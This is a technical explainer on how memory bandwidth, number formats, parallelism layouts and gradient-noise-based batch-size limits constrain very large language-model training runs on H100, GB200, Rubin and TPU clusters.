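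Memory bandwidth keeps simple operations far below an accelerator's peak arithmetic rate. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers takes one operation for every 6 bytes moved, which limits an H100 to 0.06 per cent of its peak. Programmers therefore try to merge such steps with a neighbouring matrix multiplication, so that the data travels to and from memory only once. Matrix multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in training, and they can run much closer to the peak because they use each number many times.

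Multiplying a matrix of m × k numbers by one of k × n gives m × n results. Each result takes k multiplications and about k additions, so the whole product takes 2mkn operations. The chip has to read mk + kn numbers and write mn, at 2 bytes each. Dividing operations by bytes gives:

arithmetic intensity = mkn ÷ (mk + kn + mn)

The same expression can be written as 1 ÷ (1/m + 1/k + 1/n), which shows that the intensity is always below the smallest of the three dimensions, however large the other two are.

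In a language model, m is usually the number of tokens that a chip processes together, while k and n are the sides of its piece of a weight matrix. With m = 128, k = 16,384 and n = 2,048, the intensity is about 120, so an H100 can reach at most 40 per cent of its peak and a GB200 at most 38 per cent. These figures are best cases because the formula assumes that the chip reads every number from HBM only once.

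Mixture-of-experts models easily end up with matrix products this thin. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 specialised experts in a layer, so a text of 4,096 tokens gives each expert 128 tokens on average. Software can collect tokens for the same expert from many chips, but then the network has to carry them. This is probably one reason sparse models such as Beam have a low MFU.

Adding chips can have the same effect on an ordinary model. Suppose a group of H100s multiplies 1,024 tokens by a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix, and each chip takes an equal slice of its columns. The table gives the formula's results, excluding communication time.

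| H100s sharing the matrix | Columns per chip | Operations per byte | Highest share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,048 | 655 | 100% |
| 32 | 512 | 334 | 100% |
| 64 | 256 | 202 | 69% |
| 128 | 128 | 113 | 38% |

Going from 32 chips to 128 makes the job only about 1.5 times as fast, because each chip does a quarter as much arithmetic but still has to read all 1,024 tokens.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, note that dividing a matrix multiplication among more chips must shrink at least one of its three sides. They calculate that an H100 working in 8-bit numbers needs each side to be about 896, if all three are equal, to stay busy. More tokens per step or wider layers would make the sides larger, but they doubt that either can grow without limit. Keeping very small matrices in the processor's own fast memory can partly avoid the problem.

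Free HBM can also help a chip use its bandwidth well. When Rajbhandari and colleagues tested a model with 60 billion parameters on 64 to 400 GPUs, each doubling of the number of GPUs more than doubled the speed. With more GPUs, each stored less of the model, which left room to process more tokens at once. But the total batch grew too, and a run on 294,912 chips could not keep increasing its batch this way for long before reaching the limits on useful batch size.

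### The memory wall

In 1995, William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the memory wall. They argued that if processor and memory speeds both improve exponentially but processor speed improves faster, the gap between them also grows exponentially, until memory speed alone determines how fast a program runs.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares how fast arithmetic speed and bandwidth grew in server hardware over 20 years. Peak arithmetic speed grew 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth about 100-fold and link bandwidth about 30-fold.

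The latest chips do not quite follow this trend. The table compares three Nvidia generations. "Operations per byte" is the point on the roofline where the limit changes from memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed.

| | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of HBM | HBM3 | HBM3E | HBM4 |
| Capacity | 80 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Bandwidth, TB per second | 3.35 | 8 | 19.2 |
| 16-bit peak, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4 |
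| 8-bit peak | 1.98 | 5 | 17.5 |
| 4-bit peak | none | 10 | 35 |
| Operations per byte, 16-bit | 295 | 312 | 208 |
| Operations per byte, 8-bit | 591 | 625 | 911 |
| Operations per byte, 4-bit | none | 1,250 | 1,823 |

From the H100 to Rubin, about four years apart, memory bandwidth grew 5.7-fold, compared with the 2.6-fold that Gholami and colleagues' trend would have given. Peak 16-bit arithmetic grew 4-fold, so bandwidth has gained on arithmetic in 16-bit training, and the thin matrix product with 128 tokens could reach 57 per cent of Rubin's peak. In 8-bit training, arithmetic still outpaced bandwidth, growing almost 9-fold. Because Nvidia has put most of Rubin's extra arithmetic into low-precision formats, whether memory bandwidth limits a run on these chips depends heavily on the number format it uses.

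Nvidia originally planned a higher bandwidth for Rubin, which Tom's Hardware gave as 22 TB per second at launch in *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Amir (2026) reports in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia lowered the figure in the autumn. The 72-GPU rack's capacity and arithmetic speed stayed the same, according to *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* on the Hungarian news site PCWPlus. The cut raised the number of operations Rubin needs per byte by about 15 per cent.

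Nvidia ships more than 1,000 racks a month, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). That is more than 72,000 GPUs a month if every rack holds 72. At that rate, about four months of shipments would supply a run of 294,912 GPUs.

### Shorter numbers

Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the data the chip has to move. On an H100 or a GB200 it also doubles the peak arithmetic speed, so the same matrix shapes remain memory-bound, but every matrix product can run up to twice as fast. On Rubin the 8-bit peak is more than four times the 16-bit peak. A matrix product with 128 tokens could therefore reach only 26 per cent of peak in 8 bits, compared with 57 per cent in 16, but it would still finish in half the time.

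NVIDIA projects that training a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as GB200 GPUs. Rubin has only 1.6 times the peak 16-bit throughput and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, so a fourfold gain would have to come largely from using number formats with fewer than 16 bits.

Shorter number formats help less with memory capacity. If a team stores parameters and gradients in 8 bits but does not change the optimiser state, the memory needed for all three falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 14. Activations shrink by up to half, which may matter more.

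The danger of these low-precision formats is rounding error. The 8-bit format most common for parameters and activations has only eight values from 1 up to but not including 2. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, has eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6, each positive or negative. Each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor that fits the block to this range. If one number in a block is much larger than the others, the scaling factor must fit that number, and any number smaller than about 4 per cent of it rounds to zero. These errors could accumulate over trillions of tokens, or make training unstable after weeks of apparently normal progress.

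Gholami and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training in fewer than 16 bits had been difficult without losing accuracy, though they thought mixtures of formats were promising. A year later Meta reported training its largest Llama 4 model in 8 bits. Nvidia's 2025 paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a model with 12 billion parameters trained in 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens. It nearly matched an 8-bit version on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, scoring 62.58 per cent against 62.62 per cent. However, the engineers had to keep some layers in 16 bits, and a model more than a hundred times as large might behave differently.

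A higher peak arithmetic rate does not guarantee faster training. Each GPU did about as much arithmetic per second when training Llama 4 in 8 bits as when training Llama 3 in 16 bits, so a planner should not simply double the expected throughput when switching from 16 bits to 8.

### Generating text one token at a time

In pre-training, the model processes all the tokens of a text at once, because the text already exists. When it generates text, it produces tokens one at a time, because each depends on those before it. For a single text, the matrix product then has m = 1 and an arithmetic intensity of about one operation per byte.

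Gholami and colleagues showed the effect with older models on an Intel CPU. GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, took much longer than BERT-Base, which processes a whole text at once, although the two have nearly the same structure and need similar amounts of arithmetic. The gap is larger on an accelerator. For a model with 20 billion 16-bit parameters, an H100 needs 12 milliseconds to read the 40 GB of parameters for each new token, but only 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic at its peak speed.

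When an accelerator writes many texts at the same time, it can read the parameters once for all of them. By the roofline model, an H100 would need to write about 300 texts or more at once before arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limited its speed. But it also has to store the attention results from each text's earlier tokens. With GPT-3's design, these take nearly 10 GB for a text of 2,048 tokens, so 300 texts would need 2.9 TB. Newer attention designs store far less. The chip still has to read a text's stored results for every token it adds to that text, and writing more texts at once does not reduce the amount it reads for each one.

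Memory bandwidth matters for training because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate attempts at a task before it can learn from them. A cluster may be limited by compute in pre-training and by memory bandwidth for much of the reinforcement learning that follows. The cut in Rubin's bandwidth should make little difference to pre-training but could slow memory-bound generation by up to 13 per cent.

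### Recognising a memory-bound run

The usage figure on a standard monitoring screen does little to show whether memory is the limit. For Nvidia GPUs, it is usually the share of time in which the chip was running any program, so it can be 100 per cent even when the chip spends most of its time waiting for HBM. Engineers need a profiler, which measures each operation separately. If an operation moves data at close to the chip's full bandwidth while its arithmetic rate stays well below the peak, memory is the limit. On the product with 128 tokens, an H100 would reach at most 3.35 TB per second and about 400 trillion FLOP/s. When both rates are low, the cause is more likely to be the network, a straggler or a delay on the CPU.

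Doubling the tokens in that product from 128 to 256 can confirm the diagnosis. This doubles the arithmetic, but the chip moves only 7 per cent more data because most of the traffic is the weights. If the time rises by about 7 per cent, the operation is memory-bound, but if it doubles, the arithmetic units were already the limit at 128 tokens.

If hardware FLOP utilisation is about a third higher than MFU, the chips are probably repeating whole forward passes because they lack the memory capacity to store enough activations. The run could go much faster if the team freed memory to store more of them.

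## Ways of dividing the model and the data among accelerators

Engineers can free memory on a chip by giving it a smaller part of the work. They can divide the batch, the stored parameters, the matrices inside a layer, the sequence of layers, the experts or the text. Each division requires the chips to exchange data and becomes inefficient when too many chips take part, so large runs combine several divisions.

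### Dividing the batch

The simplest method is data parallelism, the averaging of gradients between full copies of the model described earlier. The workers that hold the copies often exchange gradients in a ring, each sending only to its neighbour. On the first trip round the ring they add up the gradients piece by piece, and on the second they pass on the finished sums. With N workers, each one sends

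bytes per step = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the gradients

When workers exchange gradients, each one sends at most twice the gradients' size in data, however many workers there are. The exchange can also start before the backward pass ends, because that pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first.

Memory limits data parallelism because every worker needs room for the whole model. Batch size also limits it. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) points out that there cannot be more workers than texts in the batch. Well before that point, each worker's share of the batch becomes so small that the backward pass ends before the gradient exchange does, and the chips wait for gradients at the end of every step.

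Fully sharded data parallelism removes the memory limit. Each of N chips stores only 1/N of the parameters, gradients and optimiser state. Just before a layer runs, the chips gather its parameters from one another, and afterwards they discard them. They gather them again for the backward pass, then add up the gradients so that each chip keeps only its own part. With 16-bit numbers throughout, each chip sends

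bytes per step = 3 × (N − 1) ÷ N × size of the parameters

This is 50% more than with plain data parallelism, and the increase is larger if the chips process the batch in several portions and gather the parameters again for each. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a compromise in which Meta's chips kept the gathered parameters after the forward pass. This took more memory but avoided gathering them a second time.

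On a large cluster, this traffic is hard to overlap with computation. A chip does 6 operations per parameter for every token and sends about 6 bytes per parameter over the step, so the number of operations per byte roughly equals the number of tokens the chip processes in a step. Salpekar and colleagues measured 40 to 45 GB per second when GPUs in different parts of Meta's network exchanged gradients. At 45 GB per second, an H100 doing 450 trillion FLOP/s completes 10,000 operations in the time it takes to send one byte, so it needs about 10,000 tokens per step to avoid waiting for the network. For 98,304 GPUs, that makes a batch of nearly a billion tokens, probably far more than is useful. Sharding a model with 2 trillion parameters over the whole cluster would make each chip send 12 TB per step, which would take about four and a half minutes, while Meta's steps take 20 seconds.

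Hybrid sharding avoids most of this by sharding the model only within each replica. The replicas exchange gradients once per step, as in plain data parallelism. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta switched to hybrid sharding from sharding the model across all the accelerators in the run, partly so that healthy replicas could keep training when one failed.

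The optimiser can also limit sharding. Adam updates each parameter separately, so a matrix can be split among chips at any point. Muon, a newer optimiser, needs the gradient of a whole matrix at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek gave each chip up to five whole matrices and capped the number of chips that share the parameters outside the experts. When a run uses more chips than the cap, several groups of chips compute the same updates, which duplicates some arithmetic but saves memory overall.

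### Dividing each layer

Tensor parallelism cuts up the weight matrices themselves. Where a layer multiplies by two matrices in succession, each chip takes some columns of the first and the matching rows of the second. It can then carry its slice through both multiplications before the chips need to add up their partial results. Attention divides just as easily, by heads. In the design that Narayanan and colleagues describe, the chips combine results twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. For b texts of s tokens, a layer of width h and n chips, each chip sends

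bytes per layer = 16 × b × s × h × (n − 1) ÷ n

Adding chips hardly changes this amount, but it reduces the arithmetic each chip has to do. An ordinary dense layer has about 12h² parameters, so each chip does 72 × b × s × h² ÷ n operations. Dividing one by the other gives

operations per byte = 4.5 × h ÷ (n − 1)

The table gives estimates for a layer 16,384 numbers wide on H100s that each do 450 trillion FLOP/s. The assumed bandwidth is 45 GB per second between servers and, following Si and colleagues, eight times that within a server. The 16-, 32- and 64-chip figures for fast links are hypothetical, because an H100 server usually has only eight GPUs.

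| Chips sharing a layer | Operations per byte | Communication ÷ calculation time, fast links | Communication ÷ calculation time, network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10,533 | 12% | 95% |
| 16 | 4,915 | 25% | 203% |
| 32 | 2,378 | 53% | 420% |
| 64 | 1,170 | 107% | 855% |

Even eight chips would spend almost as long sending data over the network as calculating, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server. Too much tensor parallelism shows up in a profile as long pauses after every layer and as the thin, memory-bound matrix products described earlier.

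Software can hide part of the communication time by splitting the data into pieces and multiplying the first pieces while the rest are still arriving. In a test on a single server, Si and colleagues used this method to make a tensor-parallel calculation 1.57 times as fast. They also built a multi-server version, in which the GPUs work on data from their own server while the slower pieces arrive from the others.

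### Dividing the layers into a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism gives each chip or group of chips a set of consecutive layers called a stage. The chips split their share of the batch into micro-batches, often of one text each, so the second stage can work on the first micro-batch while the first stage starts the next. For each micro-batch, a stage sends b × s × h numbers to the next stage and later receives a gradient of the same size from it. The traffic is light and runs only between neighbouring stages.

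The drawback is idle time. Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and each stage needs time t for the forward and backward passes of one micro-batch. Every stage then has m × t of work. The last stage can't start until the first micro-batch has passed through the other p − 1 stages, and the first stage can't finish until the last gradient has come back through them. Every stage loses (p − 1) × t in total, so the step takes (m + p − 1) × t and

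idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

Narayanan and colleagues instead divide the lost time by the useful time, which gives (p − 1) ÷ m. With eight stages and eight micro-batches, this ratio is 88 per cent, although the chips are idle for only 47 per cent of the whole step.

| Stages | 8 micro-batches | 32 micro-batches | 128 micro-batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27% | 9% | 2% |
| 8 | 47% | 18% | 5% |
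| 16 | 65% | 32% | 10% |

Long pipelines work well if each one has plenty of micro-batches. A larger cluster makes this harder because it spreads the batch over more pipelines.

Early schedules ran all the forward passes before the first backward pass, so the chips had to store activations for all m micro-batches. The usual schedule now alternates forward and backward passes, which wastes as much time but stores activations for at most p micro-batches.

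Interleaving reduces the idle time by giving each chip v smaller stages from different parts of the model, for example layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. Work then reaches the last chip sooner, and the idle share falls to (p − 1) ÷ (v × m + p − 1). With eight chips in the pipeline, 32 micro-batches and v = 4, the idle share drops from 18 per cent to 5 per cent. But the pipeline sends four times as much data, and the first chip stores about 22 per cent more activations, according to the memory formula in *MoFa*. Narayanan and colleagues measured throughput gains of about 10 per cent.

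In the backward pass, each pipeline stage computes gradients with respect to its inputs and its parameters. The previous stage needs only the input gradients to continue, so zero-bubble schedules postpone the parameter gradients and compute them when the chips would otherwise be idle, before the optimiser needs them. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule sends micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends and overlaps the computation for one micro-batch with the communication for another.

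All these formulas assume that every stage takes the same amount of time. A stage with more work delays the whole pipeline, and the first and last stages are hard to balance because they also handle the vocabulary and the loss. A model can't have more stages than layers, and idle time usually keeps the number of stages below that.

### Dividing the experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips. A small network called a router chooses k experts for each token, and the chips send the token to wherever those experts are. After the calculation they send the results back. Each of these exchanges is an all-to-all, in which every chip in the group may have something for every other. With T tokens on each chip and n chips in the group, each chip sends

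numbers per exchange = T × k × h × (n − 1) ÷ n

Each layer requires two exchanges in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. The traffic per token does not depend on the total number of experts.

The volume of communication is still large. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *MegaScale-MoE* that communication took 32 per cent of the training time of one of ByteDance's internal models. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* that it can take up to 60 per cent for models like DeepSeek-V3 if the exchanges are not optimised.

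*DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition for hiding this traffic behind computation. For each pair of token and expert, the chips do 6 × h × d operations, where d is the inner width of the expert. They send 3 × h bytes, because each number goes out in 8 bits and comes back in 16. That is 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 for the largest V4 model. Computation can hide the traffic if the ratio of the chip's peak rate to its link speed is no higher than this. For an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, the ratio is about 5,500 on the fast links within a server but 44,000 over the network. The real gap is smaller because chips do not reach their peak rate, and because software can send a token once to a server that holds several of its experts.

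DeepSeek also divides the experts into small groups, or waves, so that the chips can process one wave while the tokens for the next are arriving. This made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as when communication and calculation were done separately, but *DeepSeek-V4* does not report the gain in training.

Uneven load causes a further delay. If one chip's experts receive 30 per cent more tokens than average, that chip needs about 30 per cent longer and the others wait for it. The overloaded chip may also run out of memory. Developers can penalise uneven routing during training, or drop tokens that exceed an expert's capacity. Jin and colleagues apply the penalty to all the experts on a GPU together, because the GPU's total load determines how long the others wait. Yan and colleagues forced the router to spread tokens evenly in their benchmarks, so a real run would probably be somewhat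 slower.

### Dividing the text

Context parallelism gives each chip part of a text, which spreads the activations of a long text over several chips. Most of a layer handles every token separately, but attention needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, from earlier tokens. If these are g times narrower than the layer, each of c chips sends

bytes per layer in the forward pass = 4 × b × s × h ÷ g × (c − 1) ÷ c

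and roughly twice as much in the backward pass.

Tokens near the end of a text have more earlier tokens to attend to. If two chips each take half of a text, the chip with the second half does three quarters of the attention work. Cutting the text into quarters and giving one chip the first and last makes the shares equal. Jin and colleagues tried this arrangement but still found it hard to balance real batches, and the worst batch often delayed the whole run.

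They chose a different form, sequence parallelism, in which chips divide a layer's work by token, then regroup the data by attention head to compute attention. With eight chips, communication takes about a quarter as long as with tensor parallelism. Each chip must store the full attention weights, but in a large mixture-of-experts model these are small compared with the experts.

Yan and colleagues recommend context parallelism for texts of 8,000 tokens or more, and say that below 4,000 its drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits. Meta used it to train Llama 3 on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

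### Which traffic goes where

The methods nest inside one another, so the total number of GPUs is the product of their group sizes. *WLB-LLM* (2025) gives an example with tensor-parallel groups of two, context-parallel groups of two, four pipeline stages and four data-parallel workers, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64 GPUs. Each GPU belongs to one group of every kind and exchanges different data with each group.

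The next table estimates what one chip sends when eight chips use a single method. It assumes 16-bit numbers, a layer 16,384 wide and micro-batches of one 8,192-token text. Keys and values are an eighth of the layer's width, and the router sends each token to eight experts.

| Method | Sent by each chip | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 1.9 GB | every layer, every micro-batch |
| Expert | 0.9 GB | every expert layer, every micro-batch |
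| Context | 0.2 GB | every layer, every micro-batch |
| Pipeline | 0.5 GB | every stage, every micro-batch |
| Data | 11 GB | every layer, once per step |
| Fully sharded data | 17 GB | every layer, at least once per step |

With 32 micro-batches per step, tensor parallelism sends about 60 GB per layer, compared with 11 GB for plain data parallelism. Timing matters as much as volume. Si and colleagues note that the chips often have to wait for all of the tensor-parallel traffic and part of the expert and pipeline traffic, whereas most data-parallel traffic is sent while the chips are calculating.

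Planners therefore keep the most frequent exchanges inside the scale-up domain, the small group of chips with very fast links, and let only the least frequent ones cross between buildings. ByteDance, for example, uses servers with eight GPUs and keeps sequence and expert parallelism within a server, connects the servers with pipelines, and makes data parallelism the outermost layer.

### From 8-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks

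Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 GPUs with fast links, which allows much larger groups. Yan and colleagues tuned DeepSeek-V3 for both kinds of hardware, using 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step in each case.

| | 1,024 H100s | 256 GB200s |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor group, outside the experts | 2 | 1 |
| Pipeline length | 8 | 4 |
| Expert group | 64 GPUs in 8 servers | 64 GPUs in one rack |
| Trillion FLOP/s per GPU | 368 | 1,048 |
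| Share of 8-bit peak | 19% | 21% |

On the H100s, the all-to-all exchanges crossed the network and would have taken nearly half of each step with standard software. The engineers had to overlap them with calculation, which needs extra memory. In the GB200 racks, the exchanges stayed on fast links and needed no overlap. The GB200s' larger memory also allowed a pipeline half as long. The CPUs then became the main bottleneck because they could not issue instructions to the GPUs fast enough.

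The gain from the layout is smaller than it appears from the throughput figures. A GB200 achieved 2.8 times the throughput of an H100, but its peak is 2.5 times as high. The larger fast-link group, larger memory and better-adapted software together add only about 13 per cent.

Larger racks don't remove the limit on tensor parallelism either. A GB200's fast links and arithmetic both run at about 2.5 times the H100 speeds used above, so communication across 64 chips would still take about as long as the calculation. Expert parallelism benefits more from larger racks because it keeps each expert's matrices whole.

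Attention and experts often work best with different group sizes. Yan and colleagues' method can group the same chips one way for attention and another for the experts, as long as both use the same pipeline. In one example with 256 GPUs, this raises the largest possible expert group from 8 GPUs to 64.

A run on 294,912 GPUs needs far more than 256 GPUs in each replica. Filling it with copies of the 256-GPU layout would take 1,152 copies of 64 pipelines each. That makes 73,728 pipelines, nine times the number of texts in the batch. Giving each pipeline just one text would raise the batch to 302 million tokens and still leave the chips idle for 43 per cent of each step with interleaving at v = 4, or 75 per cent without it.

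### Twelve replicas, then thirty-six

Meta's 98,304-GPU test used 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each. Every replica combined fully sharded data parallelism, tensor parallelism with overlapped communication, context parallelism and a custom pipeline schedule. The model was dense, so it needed no expert parallelism. Each replica stayed within one building, and only the gradients exchanged among replicas crossed between buildings.

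Salpekar and colleagues do not give the sizes of the groups. One possible division, used here only for illustration, is

8 (tensor) × 8 (context) × 16 (pipeline) × 8 (sharded data) = 8,192

The tensor group would fit in one server. Each replica would have eight pipelines, for a total of 96 in the run. At the measured speed, a run training a model with 2 trillion parameters would process about 74 million tokens in each 20-second step. If every text has 8,192 tokens, each pipeline gets about 94 texts per step and is idle for 14 per cent of the step, or 4 per cent with interleaving at v = 4.

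If a run grows from 12 to 36 replicas of the same design and each replica does the same amount of work, the chips within a replica store as much data as before and exchange as much with one another. Each chip holds about 0.49 GB of 16-bit gradients, and the amount it sends in the gradient exchange between replicas rises only from 0.90 GB to 0.95 GB.

However, the ring grows from 22 successive transfers to 70. Meta designed its exchange software for up to 16 participants, so 36 participants might need a different pattern, such as adding up gradients within each building first. GB200s at 45 per cent MFU would also leave less time to hide the exchange behind computation, because they would finish the same work in about 8 seconds instead of 20.

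Batch size is the harder problem. Either the batch triples, which may not help the model learn, or each replica gets a third as much work. Larger replicas can lessen that reduction, as these estimates show.

| Layout | Tokens per step | Texts per pipeline | Idle share | Idle share, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 8,192 | 74 million | 94 | 14% | 4% |
| 36 × 8,192, larger batch | 221 million | 94 | 14% | 4% |
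| 36 × 8,192, same batch | 74 million | 31 | 32% | 11% |
| 18 × 16,384, same batch | 74 million | 62 | 19% | 6% |

The last row doubles the tensor group to 16, which is possible in a 72-GPU rack but not in an 8-GPU server. This halves the number of pipelines, so each one gets twice as many texts, but tensor-parallel communication rises from about 12 to 25 per cent of calculation time before any overlap. Each rack would hold four groups of 16 and have eight chips left over, perhaps as spares. Salpekar and colleagues settled on 10 to 20 replicas because more would have put too much pressure on memory, and 18 is within that range.

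### A layout for TPUs

Google's TPUs allow a simpler arrangement. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a dense model with 31 billion parameters on 10,240 chips, divided into 40 replicas of 256. Within each replica, Google split the data 16 ways and the text 16 ways, and sharded the training state. The replicas exchanged gradients over the data-centre network. The report lists no tensor or pipeline groups.

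At 16 bytes per parameter, this model's training state takes up only about 1.9 GB per chip when split across 256 chips. TPUs of this generation also have fast links among 256 chips, so a whole replica can fit inside one scale-up domain. A model with trillions of parameters would need a larger replica. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on 8,960-chip pods, each slightly larger than one of Meta's replicas, and used data parallelism between the pods (*Gemini 2.5*, 2025).

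### Searching for a layout

A poor layout can waste a large part of a cluster. Narayanan and colleagues found that bad combinations of tensor and pipeline parallelism halved throughput, and that the right micro-batch size improved it by up to 15 per cent. Their combined layout was also 70 per cent faster than full sharding alone on models with 175 and 530 billion parameters, because it sent less data between servers. Jin and colleagues trained a model with 352 billion parameters on 1,440 GPUs up to 1.88 times as fast as with Nvidia's Megatron-LM software, though part of that gain came from better overlap and more compact communication rather than from the layout.

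Trying every layout is impractical. If the group sizes are powers of two, there are 560 ways to divide 8,192 chips among four methods. Testing each for five minutes would keep a whole replica busy for almost two days. Each layout also has many variants, which differ in micro-batch size, interleaving and recomputation. Yan and colleagues say that even their published settings may not be the best.

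Engineers start by ruling out layouts that do not fit in memory, which they can check by simulating the job on one GPU. Among the rest, they prefer small tensor, expert, context and pipeline groups, since all of these add communication. They then profile the run, remove the largest bottleneck and reconsider the layout, because the fix may free enough memory for a better one.

Performance models automate much of the search for a good layout. *MoFa* estimates the time for each operation from measured calculation speeds, and the time for each exchange from its size and the measured bandwidth. It adds these times up over the layers, then over the pipeline's filling, steady running and emptying. A search program can then compare thousands of layouts without using the cluster. Among the earlier tools *MoFa* describes, Galvatron narrows the search with decision trees and dynamic programming, and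 Lumos records a real run and replays it with altered settings.

Predictions of speed are least certain for the largest runs. *MoFa* measures bandwidth on a small cluster and multiplies it by a correction factor for larger ones, but nobody can check that factor at 294,912 chips without running a job of that size. The predictions may still rank layouts correctly even if the speeds are wrong. If the run is divided into replicas, a team can also time the best few layouts on one replica of 8,192 chips, and then mainly has to estimate how long the replicas take to exchange data.

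## How large a batch can usefully grow

If the run grows from 12 replicas to 36, as estimated above, the batch can either grow from 74 million tokens to 221 million or stay at 74 million. Both batch sizes assume a model with 2 trillion parameters, and they would be half as large with 4 trillion. At the speed of Meta's test, a step would take 20 seconds with the larger batch and about 7 seconds with the smaller one. GB200s would process the smaller batch in under 3 seconds.

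Beyond some batch size, more text barely improves the gradient. The hardware also limits how much steps can be shortened. Pipelines have idle time, and some delays, such as network latency, do not shrink with the batch. Salpekar and colleagues report 30 times as much latency between GPUs in different buildings as between GPUs in one rack. Using larger tensor groups can keep the pipelines full, but it can also make the matrix products memory-bound.

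### Gradient noise

The gradient in each step is an estimate, because a batch is a small sample of the text the model could learn from. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated how much a more accurate estimate helps training. Let G be the true gradient, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of single-example gradients, which measures how widely they scatter around G. The average of B such gradients has expected value G and covariance Σ/B.

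Suppose the optimiser takes a step of size ε along the estimated gradient, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the loss. The expected fall in loss is approximately

ε|G|² − ½ε² × (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ) ÷ B)

The first part is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which noise increases. With the best choice of ε, this becomes

fall in loss per step = largest possible fall ÷ (1 + B_noise ÷ B)

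where B_noise = tr(HΣ) ÷ GᵀHG is the gradient noise scale. If the curvature is the same in every direction, B_noise is simply the total variance of the single-example gradients divided by the squared length of G. Doubling a batch far below B_noise almost doubles the progress per step. Doubling one far above it achieves very little, since the two halves of the new batch give almost the same gradient.

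Let S_min be the number of steps the run would need with an unlimited batch. If the noise scale stays constant, a run with batch B needs

S = S_min × (1 + B_noise ÷ B)

The run processes E = B × S examples. With E_min = S_min × B_noise, that is

E = E_min × (1 + B ÷ B_noise)

Rearranging both equations and multiplying them gives

(S ÷ S_min − 1) × (E ÷ E_min − 1) = 1

The noise scale changes during real runs, so McCandlish and colleagues fit this last equation to measured runs and define the critical batch size as E_min ÷ S_min.

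| Batch ÷ critical batch | Data ÷ minimum data | Steps ÷ minimum steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Suppose a model needs at least 20 trillion tokens to reach a certain loss, and the critical batch size is 100 million tokens. At that batch size, the run uses 40 trillion tokens and takes 400,000 steps, or 93 days at 20 seconds a step. If the team triples both the chips and the batch, the run uses 80 trillion tokens and takes 267,000 steps, or 62 days. It finishes a third sooner but uses twice as many accelerator-hours. With a tenth of the original number of chips and a batch of 10 million tokens, the run would use 22 trillion tokens but take 509 days.

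### Data, loss or model size

McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale predicted the critical batch to within roughly a factor of ten across a range of tasks. The critical batch ranged from about 20 images for a simple image model to at least 10 million observations for agents playing the video game Dota 2. They expect complex reinforcement learning to be especially noisy, so larger batches may be useful in the reinforcement learning stage of training than in pre-training.

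They also found that the noise scale grows during training, as the true gradient shrinks. Kaplan and colleagues then modelled the critical batch of language models as a power law in the loss, regardless of model size. But within one run, the loss falls as the model trains on more data, so either the lower loss or the additional data could explain the growth. Comparing model sizes helps separate the two, because larger models reach a lower loss on the same data. If loss set the limit, larger models should be able to use larger batches after training on the same amount of data.

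Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that they hardly do. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and counted the steps that each batch size needed to reach a target loss. On a fixed 3 billion tokens, their fit gives a model ten times as large a critical batch only 22 per cent larger. When model and data both grew tenfold, the critical batch roughly tripled. From runs of different lengths with a 302-million-parameter model, they derived the rule

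critical batch in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

Here the "critical" batch size is the one at which a run needs 20 per cent more data than at the best batch size. Under the trade-off equation, a batch five times the critical size needs twice as much data as the best size. Some teams already use the rule as a ceiling. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes batches set at least 20 per cent below it.

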